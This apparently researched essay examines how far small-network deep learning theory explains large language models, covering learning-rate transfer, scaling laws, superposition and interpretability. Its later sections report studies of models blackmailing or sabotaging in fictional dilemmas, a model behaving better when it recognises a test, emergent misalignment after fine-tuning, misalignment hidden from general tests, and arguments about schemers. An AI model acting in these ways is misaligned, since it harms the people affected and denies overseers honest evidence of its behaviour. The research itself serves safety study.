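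Simon and colleagues cite learning-rate scaling, the edge of stability and scaling laws as part of their evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging. A pattern can hold in small and large models for different reasons, so the table has separate grades for each pattern and its explanation.

| Finding | Pattern in large models | Explanation in large models |
|---|---|---|
| The best learning rate carries over from narrow to wide networks | Confirmed, with exceptions | Partly confirmed |
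| Training reaches the edge of stability | Confirmed to about 1 billion parameters | Untested as a cause of generalisation |
| Loss falls as a power law | Confirmed | Partly confirmed |
| Networks store more features than they have dimensions | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed |
| Generalisation can lag behind fitting | Partly confirmed | Untested |
| The learning coefficient tracks complexity | Partly confirmed | Untested |
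| Fine-tuning is nearly linear | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed |

### Copying the learning rate from a small model

With the usual starting weights, the best learning rate depends on a network's width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained perceptrons on CIFAR-10 and found that the best rate shifted about tenfold as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. This is a serious problem for developers who can afford to train a model only once. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to width, so that the best base learning rate stays roughly the same.

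A linear network with one input and n hidden units, f(x) = Σuᵢvᵢx, shows where the scaling comes from. In the standard set-up, each input weight uᵢ is about 1 and each output weight vᵢ about 1/√n. One step of SGD with a learning rate of 1 adds θvᵢ to uᵢ and θuᵢ to vᵢ, where θ depends on the input and the error. The new output is

(Σuᵢvᵢ + θΣuᵢ² + θΣvᵢ² + θ²Σuᵢvᵢ)x.

Σuᵢ² is about n, the number of units, so the step changes the output by about 100θx with 100 units and 10,000θx with 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by n prevents this growth, but each input weight uᵢ then moves by only θvᵢ/n. With 10,000 units that is about a millionth of θ, so the input weights barely change and the network is lazy.

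Under μP, each vᵢ starts at about 1/n, and the learning rate is 1/n for the output weights and n for the input weights. The two middle terms become (θ/n)Σuᵢ² and θnΣvᵢ², both about θ. The output changes by about 2θx at any width, and each input weight moves by about θ. This is the rich scaling described earlier for two-layer networks. Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each layer of a deep network, and to Adam.

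Tensor Programs V tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters by transferring settings from a smaller model. The settings came from a random search on a model with 40 million parameters, which took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large one. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The new settings may not account for all of that difference, because the rerun also used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision.

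Later work mostly supports this. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites tests on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters. *Summer-22B* (2026), on training a video model, reports carrying settings from 30 million parameters to 1 billion with minimal adjustment. But *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules must be derived again for each new architecture, and it does so for a common variant of attention. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) adds that μP concerns model size and doesn't directly cover larger amounts of data.

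Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) report the main negative result in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*. They trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using a mixture-of-experts design in which each token uses only some of the weights. The models scored worse on knowledge tests when trained with settings carried over from a 2-billion-parameter model than with a learning rate from a formula fitted to small runs. In that formula, the best learning rate falls by more than half when the amount of data increases tenfold.

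### The right learning rate for the wrong reason

When a network becomes m times wider, μP divides Adam's learning rate by m. The derivation assumes that an update lines up with the layer's inputs while the existing weights do not. A given percentage change in the weights should then affect the wider layer's output √m times as much, so the percentage change at each step should be √m times smaller.

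*Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment in LLaMA-style language models with up to 1 billion parameters. μP's assumption about alignment held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the same percentage change in the weights had about the same effect at every width, so μP's smaller steps for wider models were no longer appropriate.

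The learning rate carried over anyway, because of weight decay. With AdamW, the size of a step relative to the weights eventually settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If we make the network 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16, which at first makes the relative steps four times smaller. If we also multiply λ by 16, ηλ is unchanged, and the relative steps grow back to their size in the narrow network. Without that increase in λ, they stay four times smaller, and the best learning rate carried over poorly in the experiments.

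Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they were able to largely replace it with an explicit warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually. So infinite-width theory led to a rule that works at scale, but the theory's explanation of why it works is wrong for most of training, at least in these models.

Even if the theory were right about the limit, it wouldn't explain why a small model is enough to find the best learning rate. The best learning rate has to stop changing while wider models still reach a lower loss, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues left this as an open question. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best learning rate converges as linear networks get wider, but *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points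 out that transfer is useful only if this convergence is fast.

Hyperparameters tuned on a narrow network don't always suit a wider one. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on a target that depends on a few directions of a Gaussian input. The best learning rate under μP jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, so tuning on narrower networks would have given the wrong rate. In Llama-style transformers, by contrast, a few dominant directions in each layer produced most of the fall in loss, and their contribution barely changed with width. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that these directions determine the best learning rate, while the many weaker ones account for the gains from width. If they are right, transfer depends on the data and the optimiser as well as on the scaling rule.

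### Are large models trained at the edge of stability?

For gradient descent, the edge of stability is at a sharpness of 2/η. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of its gradients, so we have to rescale the curvature in the same way. With a typical momentum of 0.9 and little weight decay, the edge of stability for Adam is at a rescaled sharpness of about 38/η.

Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, instead measured how far a model can move along its next update before the loss starts to rise, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In their GPT-style runs, this proxy and the true sharpness both rose towards the limit, levelled off while the learning rate was constant, and rose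 again when the learning rate fell.

They also applied the proxy to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Sharpness fell early, then increased for the rest of training. But the learning rate was falling for nearly all of that time, so the limit was rising too. The measurements therefore confirm that sharpness increases at this scale, but not that the model was at the edge.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested this more directly on models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At more than 3,000 checkpoints, they replaced the loss with its second-order approximation, cancelled out any downward curvature, and simulated further training at several learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at one only slightly higher, as we would expect at the edge of stability.

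Training was not always at the edge. It was there more of the time with batches of 512 or 1,024 than with 256, and it left the edge after a large enough cut in the learning rate. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, training ran at about ten times the estimated limit, and the final loss was worse.

The choice of optimiser matters as well. Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces each layer's gradient matrix with an update that moves the weights equally far in all the gradient's directions. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters using a version of Muon without momentum. Sharpness still levelled off near its limit. In the simplest model of gradient descent, the loss stops falling exactly when each step reverses the one before, but with Muon the two happened at different points.

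For small networks, the edge of stability could explain generalisation because large steps prevent training from settling at a function with big kinks around memorised noise. That argument applies to minima, but Cai and colleagues found directions of downward curvature throughout pretraining, so the models they studied had not settled at one. The downward curvature was usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature, so an approximate version of the argument might still hold, but nobody has tested one. Kalra and colleagues also note that flatter solutions generalise better in some settings and worse in others.

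### Where scaling laws come from

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters or data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Halving the last term takes about 12 times as much data. Developers use such fits to decide how large a model to train, but a fit doesn't explain why the exponents are 0.34 and 0.28.

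Kernel theory gives one possible explanation for why test error falls as a power of the number of examples. With n examples, kernel regression learns roughly the n components of the target with the largest eigenvalues. If the squared size of the i-th component falls as i^−(1+s), the error from the remaining components falls about as n^−s. The exponent s depends on the data and the kernel, so we can calculate it in advance. We can't do the same for a transformer that learns its features, because it has no fixed kernel.

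Michaud and colleagues proposed another theory in 2023, in which the loss is a sum over many separate skills. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed at a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and a model with N parameters can learn a number of skills proportional to N. If it learns the most common ones, the rest contribute a loss of about N^−a. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples that need it, D tokens are enough for about D^(1/(1+a)) skills, which leaves a loss of about D^(−a/(1+a)).

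The theory therefore links the two exponents. With a = 0.34 for parameters, it predicts 0.25 for data, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. But when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted those results in 2024, they got about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The theory would predict 0.26 for data, so the earlier agreement may have been an accident of the original fit.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that SGD can produce a power law by learning a teacher network's units one after another. The teacher has two layers and many units that point in perpendicular directions, and the p-th unit has an output weight proportional to p^−β. The student trains both layers together on fresh Gaussian inputs. It makes almost no progress on the p-th teacher unit for a time proportional to p^β, and then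 one of its own units quickly aligns with that direction. Once the student has learned a teacher unit, that unit no longer contributes to the error or interferes with the rest.

Learning each unit causes a sudden drop in the loss, but with many units the drops merge into a smooth curve. The loss falls with training time t as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until it levels off at a value proportional to m^(1−2β), where m is the student's width. If β = 1, learning the first 100 units takes ten times as long as learning the first ten and leaves about a tenth as much error.

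This is a full account of training, but the proof excludes ReLUs because it requires units that give the same output for z and −z and have an information exponent above 2. It also takes β as given, and nobody knows which β, if any, describes ordinary text.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start instead from two measured statistics of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Roughly, these could determine the exponent of a scaling law as follows. Suppose correlations fall as (distance)^−b. With D training tokens, random noise hides any correlation below about 1/√D, so a model can learn dependencies only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). If the loss still to be gained from longer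 contexts falls as (length)^−c, the excess loss falls as D^(−c/(2b)).

Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no adjustable parameters, yet its predictions closely match the exponents of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This match is much stronger evidence than an exponent fitted afterwards. The evidence covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance, and both collections are tiny compared with those used in large-scale pretraining.

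All these theories trace the power law to another power law in the data, the target or the skills. But in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs and saw scaling laws even when the data's correlations contained no power law. When they trained on text from simpler and simpler language models, the exponents changed steadily. So a theory that matches the exponents for one kind of data may not have identified the only cause of scaling laws.

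### More features than dimensions

In small networks trained on modular addition, researchers could match most hidden units to a single frequency each, but units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that networks store features as overlapping directions, so that a layer can hold more features than it has units, and showed that small ReLU networks do this.

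The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one number, h, to store them in. Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong.

Suppose a network stores two features, x₁ and x₂, as the single number x₁ − x₂, and reads them back as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If each feature is active independently with probability p, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active, and 0 otherwise, the expected squared error summed over both features is p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of p/3, which is 100 times larger when p = 0.01. The ReLU is essential because without it the second output would be −0.8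 instead of 0 when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.

Superposition may also contribute to scaling laws. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the interference between features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived a loss proportional to 1/m in toy models with strong superposition, and found that loss also falls roughly in proportion to 1/m in several families of open language models.

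Researchers train sparse autoencoders on a model's internal values to recover the features. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer ReLU network with many more hidden units than inputs. It learns to reproduce its input while keeping almost all its hidden units at zero, and researchers hope that each unit will stand for one feature. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found that artificially activating a unit often changed the model's answers in the way the unit's label suggested. This is good evidence that some directions in large models have the meanings researchers give them.

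Sparse autoencoders leave out a lot of the information in a model's internal values. OpenAI trained one with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4, and replacing GPT-4's internal values with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 units on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, and only about 30% of the features were the same.

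A sensible-sounding label is also weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automated tests rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) built classifiers from autoencoder features on more than 100 data sets, including some where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. The toy model's explanation of why networks would use superposition may well be right, but we can't yet use it to list what a particular large model has stored.

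### Delays, learning coefficients and fine-tuning

Grokking on modular addition takes many passes through a small training set, so it wasn't obvious that anything similar could happen in pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for it in the checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. For some groups of training text, the loss levelled off well before accuracy rose on related test tasks, and this happened at different times for different groups. Meanwhile, the routes that different examples took through the model's experts became more alike.

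This resembles grokking only loosely, because the modular addition networks were tested on missing entries of the table they trained on, whereas OLMoE's test tasks differ from its pretraining text. The delay might be the time it takes to learn a different skill. Nobody has traced it to a late move out of the lazy regime or to weight decay, the main explanations for grokking in small networks.

The learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as we allow less excess loss, can also be estimated in language models. Researchers do this by running a noisy version of SGD near the trained weights and averaging the rise in loss. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in the estimate to divide training into stages, during which the model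 learned first common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then how to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Urdshals and colleagues (2025) found that the estimates for Pythia, a family of open language models, were closely related to how far each model could be compressed.

These results suggest that the estimate tracks some aspect of a model's complexity. But nobody knows the true coefficient for large transformers, so we can't check how accurate the estimates are. The estimates also describe a model that already exists, so they don't test whether SGD prefers regions with a low coefficient.

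Lazy theory has the best chance of describing a language model during fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller data set, because the weights may need to move only slightly. Malladi and colleagues (2023) tested this on RoBERTa, using 14 language tasks with few examples each. The tangent kernel at the pretrained weights often described fine-tuning well when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, as in pretraining, but less often when it wasn't. As with Wei and colleagues' image networks, the kernel's useful features came from pretraining.

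Larger changes to the weights can be more useful. Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 7B on 1 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with ordinary pretraining text. Accuracy on school maths problems was usually highest when the learning rate was so large, and the share of ordinary text so small, that a single step would raise the pretraining loss. The model retained general knowledge best below that point. A mixture with about 60% pretraining text was a good compromise between the two. These experiments show that we can't assume fine-tuning always keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. They don't measure linearity directly, since a large step can raise the loss of a linear model too.

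## What does the gap mean for trusting large models?

If nobody can fully explain a network with 432 weights, explaining a language model with billions seems hopeless. ARC takes a version of this view, arguing that fully understanding networks as small as its own test cases is practically a prerequisite for ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain everything a language model computes. This is hard to dispute, because if a method can't explain what 16 hidden units do together, we would need some special reason to expect it to succeed with many thousands.

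Averaging may be one such reason. The average of 16 independent quantities varies a quarter as much as a single one, while the average of 16,000 varies less than a hundredth as much. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. Training makes units depend on one another, so we can't assume averaging works this well, but scaling laws show that some quantities behave simply in large models.

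The parts of a large model may also be easier to interpret than those of a small one. *I Can See Everything* (thezvi) quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who thinks researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (not whole neurons) had one main function. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

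This helps anyone who wants to know what a unit responds to. But five units in ARC's 432-parameter network also had clear roles, and ARC still couldn't calculate the network's accuracy from them.

So if we can't completely explain small networks, we can't completely explain large ones either, though we may still find some useful partial explanations. Whether we can trust a model without a complete explanation depends on what we can learn from testing it. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about three times in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that still allows about 300,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the uses and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and an explanation would be most valuable where these assumptions fail.

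### Would a theory of averages help?

Simon and colleagues call their proposed theory of aggregate quantities "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics. In their analogy, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, is the biology of deep learning, and the study of a model's personality and goals is its psychology. They concede that learning mechanics is the furthest from the study of personality and goals, but hope it can help indirectly, for example by showing when a network represents a concept as a single direction in its internal values. They expect theorists to answer ten open questions within a decade, including how to predict the exponents of scaling laws and how to define a "feature".

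In *Quick Paper Review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and so can't be used to audit it. Chan adds that even if learning mechanics succeeded, it would cover only part of deep learning. Chan also finds its practical results limited. The main exception is the theory of how to scale hyperparameters, including the maximal update parametrisation, but Chan argues that engineers could have found these rules by experiment or from a simple toy model.

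A few days later Chan partly retracted this. Chan had thought of the maximal update parametrisation as one brilliant person's achievement, but then learned how much it owed to earlier work on how signals travel through random networks. It was therefore part of a tradition whose results build on one another and whose predictions have come true. However, Kosson and colleagues found that the theory's explanation for the rule is wrong for most of training, which weakens the example. Chan still considers a theory of why SGD generalises, or of which features a network will learn, far from established.

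In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects to judging the field by what it can't yet explain. Vaintrob imagines people who worry that the sun will destroy the earth and have only early twentieth-century physics. They understand the hydrogen atom, a few limiting cases and some rough rules about hot bodies. None of these explains the sun, but abandoning them for that reason would be a mistake, because physicists reached the full theory by combining and improving such pieces. Results on modular addition and infinitely wide networks could be pieces of the same kind.

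Chan answered that physicists knew much more about the sun than this suggests. By the 1930s they knew what it was made of, and that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form, which accounts for its energy. Deep learning theory has scaling laws, which resemble the statistical relationships astronomers had found between the mass and brightness of stars, but it has little that corresponds to the sun's composition or source of energy. Chan prefers a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old. Kelvin didn't know about nuclear energy, and more work with the physics he had would not have corrected the figure.

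We can't tell in advance which comparison is right, but Chan's test is reasonable. A new theory should either contain an insight that the failed ones lacked or make surprising predictions that come true. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted scaling exponents from the statistics of text, which is a modest example of a surprising prediction that came true.

A commenter on Chan's review argues that the theory of learning is now quite sophisticated but still explains little about the best language models, which is evidence that the missing complexity lies in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but we have no principled way to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions. Chan replies that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues say that we need theories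 of both learning and data. The results on parities support them, because whether gradient descent learns the full parity depends on the starting weights even when the data are the same.

The commenter's example matters for safety because developers train a model to behave well in some situations and hope it will also behave well in others. They therefore need to know which situations the model treats as similar.

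### How much understanding is enough?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges methods by whether they help with a measurable task. The paper's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

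They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test. But they couldn't be sure that 8% was the true rate, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem and such interventions can have side effects.

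*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim by comparing it to debugging software. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, or can open a debugger and see at once which assumptions were wrong. The essay also argues that methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning when models change. It reports progress on specially trained sparse models, in which half a dozen units and attention channels can account for a simple behaviour. In 2022, explaining a roughly comparable behaviour in an ordinary model took more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. However, the essay reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

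One commenter on the essay thinks people can't fully understand a large model, because it absorbs so much detail from the world. To be certain of even one answer about the model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change that answer. Another thinks the pragmatic approach has a limit, because training a model to avoid setting off a detector may teach it to hide what the detector looks for.

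An explanation that covers most of a model's performance can still miss the dangerous part. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from the GPT-4 era, one participant estimates that, on a scale starting from simple word statistics, explaining less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90% might therefore miss the abilities that make the newer model risky. The other participant replies that the difference between the models probably lies in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. That helps if they know where to look, and the test-recognition example worked because Anthropic already suspected what was wrong.

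### How far does alignment training carry over?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant doesn't take that option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A very different data set, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

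The model trained on advice also behaved best in a broader automated assessment. But training on cases close to the test can improve the test score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The test alone would have misled a developer about how the model behaves in those situations.

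Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where alignment training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and in another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But they couldn't predict from this account which data would work. When they made the advice data without the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit those principles better, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19%. They found this by trying it, and they describe going through many versions of their data sets as one of the most important parts of the work.

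The result of alignment training also depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Liu and colleagues' spoiled image network was a simpler case of the same problem, which is that the final training data don't determine what a network does on new inputs.

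OpenAI reports that rewarding a model for beneficial traits in a single domain improved its behaviour in seemingly unrelated ones, and made the model harder to push towards harmful behaviour afterwards. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, because only some data sets have effects that carry over to other contexts. Developers can't tell which ones will do so before training and testing a model.

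### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Bad behaviour can also carry over to unrelated tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Secure code didn't cause it, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) attributes the 20% figure to GPT-4o and reports about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

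Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2026 that models become bad in general because this is easier to learn than behaving badly only when coding. A linear model shows how that could happen. Suppose its output measures how harmful an answer is. One input, left over from pretraining, equals 3 on every prompt. The other equals 1 on coding prompts and 0 elsewhere. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning requires an output of 1 on coding prompts. Gradient descent finds the solution closest to the starting weights, which is 0.3 and 0.1. The output on non-coding prompts is then 0.9. The weights 0 and 1 would fit the coding prompts equally well and keep the output at 0 on all other prompts, but they are about three times as far from the start.

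Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a narrow solution in a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of the solution it had reached. No run produced a model that behaved clearly better on other topics with an equal or lower training loss. This is consistent with the narrow solution being hard to reach, though they point out that all the runs may have ended in the same place.

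*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a few directions in a model's internal values that existed before fine-tuning, and its results partly fit the linear picture. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. But removing the same directions from the gradient left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6%, whereas in the linear model, blocking updates to the general weight would stop the spread completely.

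Other findings complicate the explanation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. So fine-tuning may also wear away earlier safety training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread more from tasks the aligned model had learned well than from tasks it found hard. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent improvement came from differences in answer length.

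"Easier to learn" is a claim about implicit bias, like the claim that gradient descent prefers small weights. We can prove which solution is easiest for linear models, but for language models researchers measure it by training the model both ways. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't let us predict what will happen with the next data set. Zhang and colleagues made some progress towards such a prediction by fitting a statistical model to the internal values that each test question produced before fine-tuning. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly the fine-tuned model answered the questions.

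Tests may also miss the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (Dubiński et al., 2026) found that mixing harmless data into the bad training data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, could make a model look aligned in general tests while it stayed misaligned on prompts that resembled the bad data.

### Counting possible schemers

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because this helps it pursue other goals later. Tests can't easily distinguish it from an honest model, so some researchers have tried to work out in advance which kind of model training would produce. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument based on counting. An honest model must have the fairly specific goals its developers intend. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to behave well until it is no longer at risk of being changed. On this argument,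 many more schemers than honest models are possible, so without further information we should expect training to find a schemer. Carlsmith gave the argument some weight but didn't treat it as decisive. He put the overall probability of getting a schemer at about 25% for models that are capable of scheming and trained to pursue goals by ordinary methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In the task with seven yes-or-no inputs, a learner sees 64 of the 128 answers. Of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit those answers, only about one in 220 billion gets at least 90% of the rest right. If we went by this count, we would expect a trained network to do no better than chance on the rest, but networks do much better when the rule is simple. Belrose and Pope concluded that the count of possible schemers is no evidence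 at all.

They are right about counting functions. A defender of the argument can count weight settings instead, as in the volume hypothesis, but then the large number of possible goals stops mattering. Suppose again that models are random programs, and that an honest model needs v bits to specify the intended goals, while a schemer needs s bits for the machinery to pretend and g bits for its own goal. Any one schemer has a probability of 2^−(s + g). There are 2^g goals of that length, so all the schemers together have a probability of 2^−s, compared with 2^−v for the honest model. If s is ten bits larger than v, honest models are about 1,000 times as common as schemers, and if s is ten bits smaller, the odds are reversed. Nobody knows how to measure either number in a language model.

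Even with both numbers, the argument would still need SGD to find networks roughly in proportion to their volume. The evidence for this comes from small networks on tasks such as telling even digits from odd ones, and the dependence on starting weights is evidence against it. SGD might also avoid schemers for a reason other than their volume. Carlsmith notes, for example, that a schemer has to spend some of its computation deciding when to pretend, and training may favour models that use that computation better.

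The case against scheming also depends on an unproved claim. Belrose and Pope argued that deep learning must be strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. But its usefulness mostly shows that networks do well on inputs like those they trained on, and a successful schemer would do well on those too. To rule out scheming, we would need to know that the same bias favours honest behaviour in situations that training never covered. A model's behaviour in such situations can be far from what people wanted, as in emergent misalignment, or better than they expected, as in the advice experiment.

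### Could AI systems supply the theory?

AI systems may do this research before people can. Simon and colleagues expect that human experts will stay involved during a transition period, and that a theory people can follow will help them oversee AI systems they don't fully trust.

The German trade article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes an Anthropic system that automates alignment research. It searches the literature, proposes a training method against a particular kind of misbehaviour, tries it and keeps what works. The system improved results on all ten benchmarks it worked on without making the models less capable. But each improvement was measured on the benchmark for the misbehaviour being targeted, and Kutasov and colleagues' experience shows that such a score can be a poor guide to behaviour in other situations. A faster search will also find more training methods that improve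 only the score.

Proofs are safer in this respect. If a proof checker accepts an AI's proof, we can rely on the theorem without trusting the AI. But a checker needs an exact statement, and ARC hasn't yet managed to define "mechanistic" for networks with Gaussian inputs. For a language model, someone would have to define honest behaviour precisely and specify which inputs the guarantee covers. An AI could propose those definitions too, but people would have to judge whether they capture what we care about.
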